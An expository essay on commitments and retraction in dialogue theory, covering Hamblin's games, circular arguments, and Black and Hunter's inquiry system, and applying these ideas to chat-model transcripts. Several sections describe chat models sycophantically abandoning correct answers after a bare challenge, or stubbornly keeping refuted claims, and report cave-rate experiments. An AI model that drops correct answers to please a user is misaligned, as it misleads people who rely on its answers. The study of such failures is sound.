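# Keeping or Retracting Earlier Claims in Dialogue: Commitment Stores, Belief Revision and Chat Models

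## What a commitment in dialogue is, and why taking one back is a problem

In argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another, a commitment is a proposition that a speaker is answerable for because of something they said. A person who tells a colleague that the bridge is closed can expect to be asked how they know, and the colleague may plan a route that avoids the bridge. Since the 1970s, theorists have worked on whether a speaker who later has doubts must stand by the claim for the rest of the conversation or may withdraw it, and on what terms. The same question arises with chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects and sometimes keep building on a claim already refuted in the conversation.

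### Commitment and belief

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin gave the notion its modern form in *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted a standard for good arguments that would help explain what goes wrong in bad ones. According to *A dialogue model of belief*, a later paper that builds on his work, he required that the people in the argument accept the premises, rather than know or believe them, because he saw no good way to formalise knowledge or belief. He also found "believed" too psychological a word, "conjuring up pictures of mental states". People accept a premise in words, which others can witness. Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on Hamblin, accordingly define a commitment as a proposition that someone "has gone on record as accepting".

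Douglas Walton, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea after Hamblin, explicitly distinguished commitment from belief. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) treats commitment as something others infer from what a person says and does, rather than as a state of mind. His example is the trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" Textbooks treat it as a fallacy because any direct answer admits the cheating. But the question is reasonable if the witness has already admitted under cross-examination that she cheated. We can tell this from her earlier answers, without knowing what she or the questioner believes.

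A person can be committed to a claim that they believe is false. *A dialogue model of belief* gives two examples. In the first, a small investor believes, deep down, that only the stockbroker is likely to profit from his trades, but greed leads him to accept the broker's forecast of enormous gains. In the second, a suspect confesses to a murder on videotape. The tape is evidence of the suspect's commitment, even if the suspect knew the confession was untrue and made it to protect a brother.

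Because this definition leaves out belief, a list of a speaker's commitments can reveal a contradiction but not a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The advantage is that outsiders can check what a speaker is committed to, which is important for software. *A dialogue model of belief* describes a rule under which program A may tell program B something only if A believes it. Programmers have no obvious way to implement this rule because nobody can say what A believes, so many artificial intelligence researchers turned to commitments instead. The same approach makes sense for chat models, since it is contested whether they believe anything, but anyone can read what they have asserted in the conversation.

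### Stores, assertions and concessions

To stay consistent, a speaker needs a list of their earlier statements to check each new one against. Hamblin called such a list a commitment store and described it as "a running tally of a person's commitments". In the dialogue games that he and his successors designed, each participant has a store that both sides can see, and each move changes the stores in a fixed way. For example, stating something adds it to the speaker's store.

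In a cumulative store nothing ever leaves. In a retractable store a participant may remove commitments under stated rules. Hamblin described games of both kinds, and Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, gave the first kind a general definition. In slightly simplified notation, let C(i) be a participant's store after move i. The store is cumulative if, for every proposition A and all moves i and j with i earlier than j:

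if A is in C(i), then A is in C(j).

Their own wording is a little stronger. They assign each proposition 1 or 0 at each point, depending on whether it holds there, and require both values to persist. Taken literally, this would also stop anything new from entering the store. But their example of a cumulative system, the philosopher Saul Kripke's model of growing knowledge, keeps only the 1s fixed, and that is the useful sense of "cumulative".

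For the person who has it, a commitment is more like a task than an entry on a list. Krabbe (1990), in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, divides a commitment into a subject who has it, a bond backed by some sanction, and an object, which is what the subject has to do. When a student hands in a paper, her professor acquires a commitment to grade it, and does her job badly if she doesn't. With claims, the tasks are moves in the conversation, such as defending a proposition or letting it pass without challenge.

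An assertion is a commitment that the speaker must defend if challenged, while a concession is a commitment that the other side may use as a premise but the speaker need not defend. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) relies on this distinction, and most of its examples involve Peter and Olga discussing the weather for skating. Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, and Olga asks why. Peter asks whether she agrees that the almanac is right, and she says yes. He would be wrong to then demand her reasons, because she only allowed him to use the claim, perhaps on trust, and he still has the burden of proof. Every assertion is also a concession, since a speaker who is ready to defend a claim can hardly forbid the other side to use it, but not every concession is an assertion.

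Retracting a claim ends the speaker's commitment to it from then on. Retraction is easy to confuse with denying that one ever made the claim ("I never said so"), which is a dispute about what was said, or with asserting the opposite. In Hamblin's notation, a speaker retracts a statement S by saying "No commitment S", which removes S from the speaker's commitment store without adding not-S. For example, someone who retracts the claim that the bridge is closed need not claim that it is open.

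### The dilemma of retraction

Krabbe, a Dutch logician who worked with Walton on these questions, described the problem for persuasion dialogues, which start from a difference of opinion and aim to settle it by argument. Suppose one speaker gets the other to admit that a witness is trustworthy, and concludes that the other must accept the witness's statement. The other replies, "Perhaps he is not really trustworthy." If that reply is always available, no argument can settle the disagreement, because each side has to argue from what the other has granted. Krabbe points out that one side can keep changing the commitments the other was counting on even when both agree entirely on who said what, so keeping better records would not help.

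But banning retraction is no better. As Krabbe puts it, a person who never takes anything back, even when faced with cogent arguments, "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant". Someone whose statements turn out to contradict one another has to give up at least one of them. Krabbe also argues that resolving a dispute requires retraction, because either one party must give up the thesis or the other must give up doubting it.

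This last argument needs a qualification. Giving up a doubt is a retraction in Krabbe's sense, because he counts doubt as a position that a participant holds. But in a store that lists only statements, a doubter who is persuaded just adds a statement. A discussion under purely cumulative rules could therefore still end in agreement, but only in favour of whoever put the thesis forward. That seems a sufficient reason to reject such rules for settling disputes, and it is more precise than the general principle that people ought to be open-minded.

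The problem is to find rules that permit retraction where reason requires it or where it does no harm, and that forbid or penalize it where it would wreck the discussion. In *Commitment in Dialogue*, the 1995 book that Krabbe's paper builds on, Walton and Krabbe hold arguers to their commitments in some cases and let them withdraw in others. How strict the rules should be depends largely on the purpose of the conversation. An inquiry, in which the participants cooperate to find a proof or refute one, calls for much stricter rules than a discussion of what to do next.

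### What a chat model has instead of a store

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) explains that most chat systems retain only the transcript between turns. Each time the user writes something, the software sends the whole conversation so far to the model, which produces the next reply from it. New messages go at the end, so when a user corrects an earlier statement, the correction goes there too and the original statement stays where it was.

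A transcript lists what people said, so it differs from a cumulative store, which lists what a speaker still stands by. If a model writes at the third turn that a train leaves at nine, and at the seventh that it leaves at ten, both sentences appear in the transcript in the same form, and nothing marks which one still stands. A reader or a model can usually work out which does, but the model has to do so again at every turn. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded Continuation* that the missing piece is a maintained record of which claims are still in force and what each of them rests on. Without one, they argue, it is hard to tell, for example, which assumptions a current decision depends on, even when the model has every relevant sentence in front of it.

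Barry and Hines found that, in three sample conversations under ordinary chat conditions, an average of 71.4 per cent of the text (counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models process) was out of date or no longer relevant. They had designed the three tasks around a correction, a late constraint and an abandoned digression, so the figure illustrates how such text can accumulate and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

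The evidence is mixed on whether abandoned claims do harm when they stay in the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three models on questions that each had at first answered correctly, later telling them to answer from their own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". One model was right in 41 of 46 cases when it saw none of the earlier conversation, but in only 16 when it saw all of it. Its false answers rose from none to 17. The other two models each got just two fewer answers right with the full conversation, out of 34 and 31 cases. For at least some models, then, an instruction to disregard a claim is not a reliable substitute for marking the claim as withdrawn.

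Developers can add a commitment store outside the model. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes language models arguing under Hamblin-style rules, which needed separate model calls to keep the stores up to date. One call checks whether a new claim is already in the speaker's store, and another checks whether the speaker has just retracted something. This makes the store explicit, but it is only as accurate as the model's interpretation of each utterance.

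Deleting the old sentence also fails as a remedy, because it treats a withdrawn claim as one that was never made. *Transfiver* (2026) compared deletion with retraction on 44 conversation records in which a user had stated a value and later replaced it. When asked for the current value, the model received exactly the same lines whether the software left the old entry out of the model's input or marked it as retracted. Only the system with retraction could also answer what the value used to be.

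### Sycophancy, stubbornness and the evidence about them

A model is sycophantic when it gives a user's view more weight than the evidence warrants. The opposite fault is stubbornness, when a model gives its own earlier claim more weight than the evidence warrants. Both definitions depend on the evidence, not on whether the model changes its answer. Suppose a model has said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user types "Are you sure?" This is a bare challenge, an objection that offers no reason, evidence or rival answer, and a model that drops Canberra because of it is sycophantic. If the model had said Sydney and the user had quoted an atlas, dropping Sydney would have been a correction and keeping it would have been stubborn.

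Formal theory supplies norms for such cases, along with proofs about which norms can work together and which are unworkable. Krabbe noted in 1990 that no mechanical test can detect every inconsistency in a reasonably rich language, so nobody could apply a rule that makes speakers lose as soon as their commitments become inconsistent. A debate rule or an instruction to a chat model can feasibly forbid outright self-contradiction, but not every hidden contradiction.

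The norms of dialogue theory are also designed for a purpose that may not be the user's. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter claims that the skating weather is holding, Olga asks "Why?", and Peter answers "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a correct and even successful dialogue, because the dispute is over and nobody has to defend a thesis they no longer want. By that standard, the model that dropped Canberra did nothing wrong. But the user had asked for the capital of Australia and had no dispute to settle. Rules about who must defend what don't specify how much evidence a change of mind requires. For that we need the theory of belief revision, which concerns how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it.

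Neither theory can predict what a given model will do, but experiments can to a limited extent, by measuring how often the model changes its answers. The cave rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a challenge or new evidence. Both rates are needed because a model that never changes an answer has a perfect cave rate of zero but also a correction rate of zero. To measure either one, the experimenter must know the right answer, which is possible for arithmetic and geography but much less often for the advice that people ask chat models for.

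Evidence from deployment, when the public is using a model, also covers that kind of conversation. It can show how people relying on a model's answer were affected when the model gave way or held to it. It is poor evidence of how often either happens, since cases come to light when something has gone noticeably wrong, and of why, since developers tend to change several things about a model at once.

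## Dialogue games with and without retraction

Argumentation theorists test rules for keeping and withdrawing claims by building games that run on those rules. Hamblin called such a game a dialectical system, meaning "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues", a definition quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010). In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011), Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, suggests that Hamblin cared less about fallacies than his title implies. Mackenzie thinks Hamblin used them to illustrate the broader idea that hard questions about logic become more tractable when we imagine two people talking. To separate the legal dialogues from all the possible ones, Hamblin worked one turn at a time, asking what could come next if everything so far had been legal.

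### Hamblin's Why-Because game

Hamblin's main game with retraction is the Why-Because-System-with-Questions. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and White goes first. Each has a store containing a finite set of statements, which at the start includes the axioms of the game. There are five kinds of move, with these effects under the rules as Woods and Walton give them:

| Move | Speaker's store | Hearer's store | What the hearer must do next |
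|---|---|---|---|
| Statement S | S goes in | S goes in, unless the hearer at once denies S or says "No commitment S"; if the hearer asks "Why S?", S waits until the hearer accepts the reasons | Nothing in particular |
| No commitment S | S comes out, unless it is an axiom | No change | Nothing in particular |
| Question S, T? | "S or T" goes in | "S or T" goes in, unless the hearer denies it or says "No commitment" to it | State S, state T, deny both, or say "No commitment" |
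| Why S? | No change | S goes in if it is not there already, unless the hearer denies it or says "No commitment S" | Deny S, withdraw S, restate S in terms equivalent by definition, or give a reason T together with "if T then S" |
| Resolve S | No change | S or not-S comes out, whichever the hearer chooses | Say "No commitment S" or "No commitment not-S" |

Suppose White says that the bridge is closed. If Black does not object, Black is committed to it too, because silence counts as assent. If Black asks why, White might answer that the river has flooded, and that if the river has flooded then the bridge is closed. Once Black accepts this, all three statements are in both stores. Now suppose White reads a new bulletin and says "No commitment" to the flood. The statement about the flood is removed from White's store but stays in Black's. The claim that the bridge is closed stays in both, although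 White has given up the only reason offered for it. The rules delete only what the speaker names, and nothing in the store connects a claim to its reasons. He and colleagues, discussed earlier, want chat systems to keep this kind of connection.

The rule for questions handles trick questions like Walton's about cheating on income tax. Asking "Have you stopped cheating, or are you still cheating?" commits the questioner to the view that one or the other is true. The witness takes on the same commitment only if she fails to reject it, and she may always answer "No commitment."

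Resolve is the nearest thing in the game to a demand for consistency. If Black's store contains both S and not-S, White can make Black drop one of them. But Black chooses which one, and may well keep the statement with less evidence for it. Later designers also specified when a player may make this demand. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes a system that builds on Hamblin's and Mackenzie's work. The system allows the demand only if the hearer's commitments obviously contradict one another, or if the hearer has just withdrawn or questioned something that plainly follows from them. In the second case the hearer must either give up a premise or accept the conclusion.

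Treating silence as assent makes the demand to resolve a contradiction easy to abuse. Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, had two programs debate capital punishment under the rules of a game descended from Hamblin's. One program said that capital punishment was acceptable, and the other replied that it was not. The game had automatically added the first program's statement to the second's store, so the first told the second to resolve the contradiction there. Hamblin's own rules avoid this absurdity, since an immediate denial keeps a statement out of the hearer's store. But a player who hears a denial and carries on without objecting becomes committed to both the statement and its denial.

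Hamblin did not require stores to be consistent. He thought that such a rule presupposes "the ability to detect even very remote consequences of what is stored", and that it would make nonsense of some dialogues the game ought to allow. The stores are also not logically closed, so a player is not committed to everything that follows from what is already in the store. A closed store that contained any statement would be infinite. Because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a player with a closed store who accidentally said both S and not-S would be committed to every statement in the language, and withdrawing S afterwards would leave all the rest. In a store that is not closed, a contradiction affects only the statements involved, and the players can repair it when one of them notices it.

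Hamblin suggested that a particular game might count "very immediate" consequences of a player's commitments as commitments too. A player might then withdraw T while still holding S and "if S then T". According to Woods and Walton, Hamblin would have left how to handle this to the rules of each game.

Even in this game some commitments are permanent. Nobody can withdraw an axiom or ask for a reason for one. The system in *Dialethic Dialogue* similarly protects elementary steps of logic. The philosopher John Woods pointed out a drawback, using the example of disjunctive syllogism, the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. Some logicians reject that step, but under these rules they can challenge it only if it is invalid, which is the question they are trying to discuss. So a fixed core helps players who agree about it, but nobody can use the game to settle a disagreement about the core.

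### The Obligation game

Hamblin also formalised a game with no move for taking anything back. He based it on the *obligationes*, a form of disputation common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The two disputants first agreed on a statement, the *positum*, which was usually false. One of them, the respondent, agreed to answer as if it were true. The opponent then proposed further statements, and the respondent had to grant, deny or doubt each one without contradicting himself. When the opponent declared that time was up, they considered whether the respondent had answered well.

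Forbidding retraction makes sense in this exercise because the respondent's job is to stay consistent. If he could withdraw any awkward answer, the opponent could never catch him in a contradiction. Holding to a false statement also does no harm, because the obligation ends with the session. The situation is different when someone asks for reasons to find out whether a claim is true, and will act on the answer after the conversation.

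### Cumulative systems and Kripke's trees

In their 1978 paper in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* 7, Woods and Walton looked for a property that would distinguish the two games and also apply to theories of knowledge, which have no players. They called it cumulativeness. Their definition gives each proposition the value 1 or 0 at each point, which may be a turn of a game or a state of someone's knowledge. A proposition must then keep its value, whether 1 or 0, although in their main example only the 1s stay fixed.

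That example comes from Kripke, who used branching trees to interpret intuitionistic logic. Each point in a tree represents a state of the evidence, and a proposition counts as verified at a point if the information there is enough to ground it. In the example that Woods and Walton discuss, only A is verified at the starting point, G. From G an inquirer may move to a point where C is also verified, or to a different point, H2, where B is also verified. From H2 the inquirer may go on to verify C, or may learn something that rules C out for good. Any proposition verified at one point remains verified at every later point the inquirer reaches.

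This tree does not satisfy the definition as printed, because B has the value 0 at G and the value 1 at H2, which comes after G. Woods and Walton's proof that Kripke's trees are cumulative relies only on the 1s persisting, so the printed definition looks like a slip, and correcting it leaves their argument intact. Only the 1s should persist, because a 0 in these trees means only that the inquirer cannot yet establish B. To assert "not B" at G, the inquirer would have to know that no later point verifies B.

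With the corrected definition, the Obligation game is cumulative and the Why-Because game is not, which is the contrast Woods and Walton wanted.

### How retraction lets a circle in

Woods and Walton were interested in cumulativeness because of the fallacy of begging the question, in which an argument relies on what it is supposed to prove. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, discusses a standard example. A bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks how he knows that Jones can be trusted, Smith gives his own assurance. This argument cannot remove the manager's doubts about Smith because it depends on Smith's word. The fault is not one of deductive logic, since even "A, therefore A" is valid.

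Hamblin considered two extra rules for keeping such circles out of his game:

- A player may ask "Why S?" only if S is in the hearer's store and not in the player's own.
- A player who answers "Why S?" with reasons may use only statements that are already in both stores.

Together these rules block the simplest circular arguments. If Black answers "Why A?" with B, then B must already be in White's store. White therefore may not ask "Why B?", so Black cannot answer it with A.

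Woods and Walton found a way round the rules. Their example uses bare letters, but the bank's problem fits it well. Let A be "Smith can be trusted" and B be "Jones can be trusted". Smith and Jones vouch for each other, so both players accept "if A then B" and "if B then A". Black accepts A and B, while White starts out accepting only B. The dialogue then has four steps:

1. White asks why A. Black answers with B and "if B then A", both of which White already accepts.
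2. White grants A, and Black changes the subject.
3. White gets nervous about Jones, withdraws B, and asks why B. Black answers with A and "if A then B", both of which are now in White's store.
4. White grants B again.

Every move is legal, yet Smith and Jones have vouched for each other and White has ended up trusting both. The withdrawal at step 3 makes this possible. White could not ask for a reason for B while B was in his store. Withdrawing B allowed him to ask, but A stayed in his store, and Black could then use it as a premise.

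Woods and Walton call White inconsistent at step 3 because he is committed to A and to "if A then B" but not to B. Strictly speaking, his store contains no contradiction. He has declined to accept an obvious consequence of his commitments, which Hamblin's rules allow.

A cumulative rule would stop the dialogue at step 3, because White could not withdraw B and so could not ask for a reason for it. The same applies to circular arguments of any length. Every reason must already be in both stores, and under a cumulative rule it stays there, so neither player can ever question it.

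But this rule is much too strong, because it blocks honest follow-up questions as well as circular arguments. A manager who had accepted that Jones was trustworthy could never ask for evidence about Jones, even if Smith had excellent independent evidence. In a game with both of Hamblin's extra rules, a player who wants to ask for the reasons behind a reason must first withdraw a commitment.

Kripke's trees suggest a less drastic way to use cumulativeness. Along any path through a tree, each proposition is verified once and stays verified, so we can order propositions by when they were established. Theorists have taken inquiry to be cumulative partly because of the idea that knowledge should build up in an order like this. Woods and Walton propose that the conclusion of an argument must be new when the inquirer draws it. Under that rule, A cannot be established from B on one occasion and B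 from A on another, since each would have to come before the other. The rule is still necessary, because a tree alone does not prevent someone from "concluding" what they already knew. Retraction disturbs the order, because in White's store B is present before A, is removed, and then returns after A.

Woods and Walton were not sure that their example was a fallacy. In a game that permits retraction, White may give up B and later accept it again. We could accuse him of vacillating, but that is different from accepting a circular argument. Much depends on why he accepts A at step 3. They considered a definition on which A is "grounded" on B if one player states A on the turn after the other has offered B and "if B then A". By that test, White's acceptance of A rests on B and his later acceptance of B rests on A, so the dialogue is circular. But if A really rested on B, it seems that he should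 have given up A when he gave up B. He might reasonably have kept A if he had other grounds for it by then. They decided that the definition was inadequate to settle the question, and that cumulative systems gave a simpler model of the fallacy.

### Mackenzie's reply

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) took up the problem in the next volume of the same journal, with a game called DC that allows retraction but still aims to exclude question-begging. The two programs argued about capital punishment under a version of DC amended by David Moore. As Yuan and colleagues set out its rules, a player who asks "Why P?" loses P from their own store, and the challenge is added to that store. The other player may not answer any challenge with a statement that the questioner has under challenge.

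The rules now block the simplest circular argument without banning the withdrawal of claims. Suppose Black asserts A and White asks why, which puts a challenge to A in White's store. Black answers with B, and B and "if B then A" go into both stores. White then asks why B, which removes B from White's store. Black cannot legally answer with A, because White's challenge to A is still there. Players can withdraw claims in this game, but none of the rules that Yuan and colleagues list removes a challenge, so the store is in effect cumulative for challenges.

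Woods and Walton answered in 1982 that DC wrongly bans some harmless sequences as question-begging. Yuan and colleagues found an example in debates between their programs. One program, Simon, asked why innocent people get killed. The other, Chris, gave a reason, and Simon did not object. Several turns later, Chris used the claim that innocent people get killed to answer a challenge about something else, and the program acting as referee stopped Chris for begging the question. The arguments were absurd because the programs chose at random among the available moves, but the objection to the ruling is right. Chris had defended the claim and Simon had not objected to the defence, so the claim was no longer in dispute.

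Mackenzie later amended the rule so that a player may use a statement if the questioner has not challenged it, or if it follows by a single logical step from other statements in the questioner's store. This gives the right result in both cases. Simon still holds the reason Chris gave him and the conditional linking it to the claim, so Chris can use the claim again. In the circle about A and B, White still has "if B then A" but has lost B, so A does not follow from anything he holds and Black cannot use it.

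Mackenzie's case that retraction can be combined with a ban on circular arguments is therefore the stronger one. The 1982 objection is a good one against his original rule, but he met it in this case by changing one clause, without making any claim permanent. Woods and Walton were right in 1978, however, that cumulative systems are simpler, because Mackenzie's game requires a record of who has questioned what and whether the support for a questioned claim still stands.

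His amendment does not catch every case. Yuan and colleagues describe a debate in which Chris supported a minor claim with "capital punishment is not acceptable", the thesis he was supposed to defend. Simon had never asked "Why?" about the thesis, so the amended rule would allow this. They also report that Mackenzie wrote in 1994 that neither his theory nor Walton's dealt with the fallacy adequately.

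Yuan and colleagues designed another game, DE, to improve on DC. In DE a player may answer a challenge with a statement that the questioner is committed to, one that follows directly from the questioner's commitments, or one that has never been in the questioner's commitment store. They ran the same programs under the new rules and examined three of the debates. Of 146 legal moves, 11 answered a challenge with a statement, and they judged that none of these begged the question. Under DC they had judged 19 of 258 legal moves fallacious. The result is encouraging, but they relied on their own intuitions about which moves were fallacious, and 11 answers are too few to show that the rules prevent all circular arguments.

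In fact DE permits Black to use A in his answer in the 1978 example. White explicitly accepts A at step 2 and never retracts it, so A is still one of his commitments when he asks why B. If White had said nothing at step 2, the same answer would have been illegal, because A would have depended on B, which would have been removed from his commitments. Whether the answer ought to be legal depends on White's grounds for A, which make no difference to DE's commitment stores here. Walton requires premises that the doubter accepts independently of the conclusion. If White trusts Smith only because of Jones, the argument is circular, but if he has since seen Smith's accounts, Black is entitled to rely on them.

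A store can be designed to hold this information. *Dialethic Dialogue* describes a system in which, when a player defends a claim, both players' stores gain a record linking the claim to the reason given for it. If a player later challenges that reason, the reason and the record both disappear from that player's store.

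## Inquiry dialogues, in which nothing asserted is withdrawn

In an inquiry dialogue, nobody starts with a thesis to defend, unlike the two programs that argued about capital punishment. Walton and Krabbe classify dialogues by their starting situation, the participants' shared goal, and each participant's own aim. In their classification, as quoted in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009), an inquiry starts from "general ignorance" and aims at the "growth of knowledge and agreement", and each participant wants to "find a 'proof' or destroy one".

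Strict rules on retraction suit inquiry because people build a proof in steps. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka (2015), in *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments*, describe inquiry as an incremental process that "builds on established facts". Suppose engineers investigating a collapsed bridge establish that one bolt failed first, then spend a month working out why. If they then withdraw that finding, the month's work loses its basis. The engineers should therefore accept a finding only once they have established it, after which they should not need to withdraw it.

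Participants in an inquiry also have less to retract than the parties to a dispute, because they begin in ignorance and have no thesis to give up.

The case for strict rules rests on a weak assumption, that participants can tell when they have established something. Doctors, for example, often have to reason from findings that later turn out to be wrong. Black and Hunter had medicine in mind when they designed their system. It allows unreliable claims into the record and never removes them, but the conclusions can still change.

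### Black and Hunter's system

The system has two software agents, each with a finite set of beliefs that may contradict one another. A belief is a pair (φ, L), where φ is either a simple statement, such as b or not-b, or a rule, such as b → c ("if b then c"). L is a preference level, and 1 is the best. For instance, a rule from an established clinical guideline might have a better level than the result of a small trial. Any belief can be challenged, whatever its level.

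The agents combine beliefs into arguments, using definitions that Black and Hunter adapted from an existing logic for reasoning with unreliable information:

- An argument ⟨Φ, φ⟩ consists of a claim φ and its support Φ, a consistent set of beliefs from which φ follows, with nothing superfluous in it.
- The level of an argument is the level of the least preferred belief in its support.
- One argument attacks another if its claim contradicts the other's claim, or the claim of a smaller argument contained in the other.
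- The attack succeeds, and the first argument defeats the second, if its level is at least as good as the level of the argument whose claim it contradicts.

A defeater may have defeaters of its own, so the agents arrange the arguments in a dialectical tree, with the argument they are examining at the root and each argument's defeaters directly below it. They then decide which arguments are defeated, working up from the bottom. An argument with nothing below it is undefeated. Any other argument is undefeated only if all the arguments directly below it are defeated. If the root is undefeated, its claim is warranted.

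Some restrictions keep the tree finite and sensible. No argument may appear twice on the same branch, and the arguments on one side of a branch must be consistent. If an argument defeats another of the same level, only an argument with a better level can defeat the first.

Black and Hunter distinguish two types of inquiry. In an argument inquiry, the agents try to construct an argument that neither could construct alone. In a warrant inquiry, they construct a tree of arguments to find out whether a particular argument survives the objections to it. An earlier version of their system, from 2007, covered only argument inquiry.

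One of Black and Hunter's examples combines the two. A breast surgeon has to decide whether a patient should have a mammogram. Black and Hunter warn readers not to rely on the medicine. One agent holds the patient's record, which shows that she has non-cyclical breast pain and is pregnant. The surgeon's agent has a level 3 rule that non-cyclical pain calls for a mammogram and a level 1 rule against mammograms during pregnancy. Neither agent can construct an argument alone, because one has only facts and the other has only rules.

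The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry about the mammogram and, within it, an argument inquiry about the first rule. The premises and conclusion of that rule go into a query store, a list of the statements for which the agents are seeking arguments. The patient's agent supplies the two facts about the pain, and the surgeon's agent combines them with its rule to form the argument for a mammogram, which has level 3. A second argument inquiry produces the argument against a mammogram, which has level 2 because the patient's agent holds its belief about the pregnancy at that level. Level 2 is better than level 3, so the second argument defeats the first, and the warrant inquiry ends without a warranted argument for a mammogram.

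The agents have only three kinds of move: opening an inquiry, asserting an argument, and offering to close. Each agent has a commitment store, empty at the start, which changes only when that agent asserts something. If CS(t) is an agent's store after move t, then:

CS(t) = CS(t − 1) ∪ Φ, if the agent asserts ⟨Φ, φ⟩ at move t;

CS(t) = CS(t − 1), otherwise.

No move removes anything from a commitment store, so the stores are cumulative. They last for one dialogue, including any nested inquiries, and the next dialogue starts with empty stores. Each agent may use the contents of the other's store in its own arguments, which is how the surgeon's agent could use the facts about the pain.

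The rules of a dialogue usually allow an agent several legal moves, and Black and Hunter specify which to make in what they call the exhaustive strategy. An agent asserts a legal argument if it can construct one from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. If it can't, it opens an argument inquiry about a rule it believes, if it legally can. Otherwise it offers to close, and the dialogue ends when both agents offer to close in succession. To keep a warrant inquiry on topic, the rules let an agent assert an argument only if it is the first for the topic or would change the tree.

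### What is on record and what is warranted

A conclusion can be overturned while every statement stays on record, as in this example. Let b be "the river has flooded", c be "the bridge is closed" and d be "the water is below the banks". Agent 1 believes b and b → c, both at level 2. Agent 2 believes d and d → not-b, both at level 1. The agents hold a warrant inquiry about c. The table omits the moves that open and close inquiries.

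| Assertion | Agent 1's store | Agent 2's store | Is c warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 asserts c, supported by b and b → c | b, b → c | Empty | Yes |
| Agent 2 asserts not-b, supported by d and d → not-b | b, b → c | d, d → not-b | No |

After the first assertion, the tree contains only the argument for c, and nothing defeats it. Agent 2's argument contradicts b, which is part of the support for c. Its level is 1, which is better than b's level of 2, so it defeats the argument for c. For the same reason, agent 1 cannot use b to defeat agent 2's argument.

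Agent 1 has not retracted its claim that the river has flooded, but the agents no longer have a warranted argument that the bridge is closed. They have no argument that it is open either, so the question is unsettled, as it would be if agent 1 had retracted its claim.

A defeated conclusion can also become warranted again. Suppose agent 1 believes, at level 1, that the fields beside the river are under water, and that if they are, the water is not below the banks. When agent 1 asserts both beliefs, it defeats agent 2's argument by contradicting d at an equal level. If agent 2 has no better argument in reply, c is warranted again, although nobody has restated it.

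In Hamblin's game, by contrast, the claim that the bridge was closed remained after White withdrew the claim about the flood, because Hamblin's stores contain conclusions. Black and Hunter's stores contain only the support for each argument, so the conclusion c never enters a store, and its status depends on all the support in both agents' stores.

Conclusions can therefore change even when nothing is removed from the record. In Kripke's trees the conclusions also accumulate, but in Black and Hunter's system only the stores do, and new premises can make a previously warranted claim unwarranted. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. A chat transcript also keeps every statement, but it has no preference levels to settle which of two conflicting statements prevails.

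### What the proofs guarantee

Black and Hunter compare the result of a dialogue with the result that a single agent would reach if it held all the beliefs of both. If Σ1 and Σ2 are the two sets of beliefs, the benchmark is their union, Σ1 ∪ Σ2. When both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, the following results hold:

- Every argument that an argument inquiry produces is one that the single agent could construct (soundness).
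- When an argument inquiry ends, it has produced every argument the single agent could construct for the statements in its query store (completeness).
- If a warrant inquiry ends by accepting an argument, that argument is undefeated in the single agent's tree (soundness).
- If the argument at the root of a warrant inquiry is undefeated in the single agent's tree, the inquiry accepts it (completeness).

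The proof for warrant inquiries shows that the agents end up with the same tree as the single agent. Their tree has no extra branches, because everything in the stores came from one of the agents. It also has every branch of the single agent's tree, because neither agent offers to close the dialogue while it has an argument that would add a branch, or an inquiry to open that might lead to one. Every dialogue ends, because the agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat a move.

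The proof depends on stores that only grow. If an agent withdrew an argument, it could not assert that argument again, and the final tree might lack a branch that the single agent would have.

These results are stronger than those for comparable systems. According to Black and Hunter, one earlier inquiry protocol could end without finding an argument that the agents' combined beliefs contained. Another group had proved soundness and completeness only when a single agent could construct each argument alone, which would exclude the mammogram example.

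Black and Hunter's agents share only what could be relevant to the topic. Pooling all their beliefs at the start would be simpler, but Black and Hunter avoid this because medical records are private and large sets of beliefs take a lot of resources to transmit.

Black and Hunter acknowledge that matching the single agent is not always desirable. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the best result may be the one the consultant would reach without the student's beliefs. The benchmark also does not measure truth, so if both agents believe something false and neither has evidence against it, a sound and complete dialogue will preserve the mistake.

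The completeness result for warrant inquiries also concerns only one argument for the topic, the first that either agent asserts, which becomes the root of the tree. A failed inquiry therefore shows only that this argument failed. Suppose that agent 1 also believes, at level 1, that the police have put up barriers, and that if they have, the bridge is closed. If agent 1 asserts the argument about the flood first, agent 2 defeats it. Agent 1 may not then assert the argument about the barriers, because a second argument for the topic would not change the tree. The dialogue ends without a warranted argument that the bridge is closed, although the combined beliefs contain an undefeated one. Which argument goes first depends on an arbitrary numbering that the strategy uses to choose among assertions.

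### Mistakes that the agents cannot admit

An agent in this system can argue against its own earlier assertion. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, agent 1 asserts an argument for b and, at its next turn, one for not-b. This is the closest an agent can come to saying "I was wrong", and to do it the agent needs evidence for the contrary claim.

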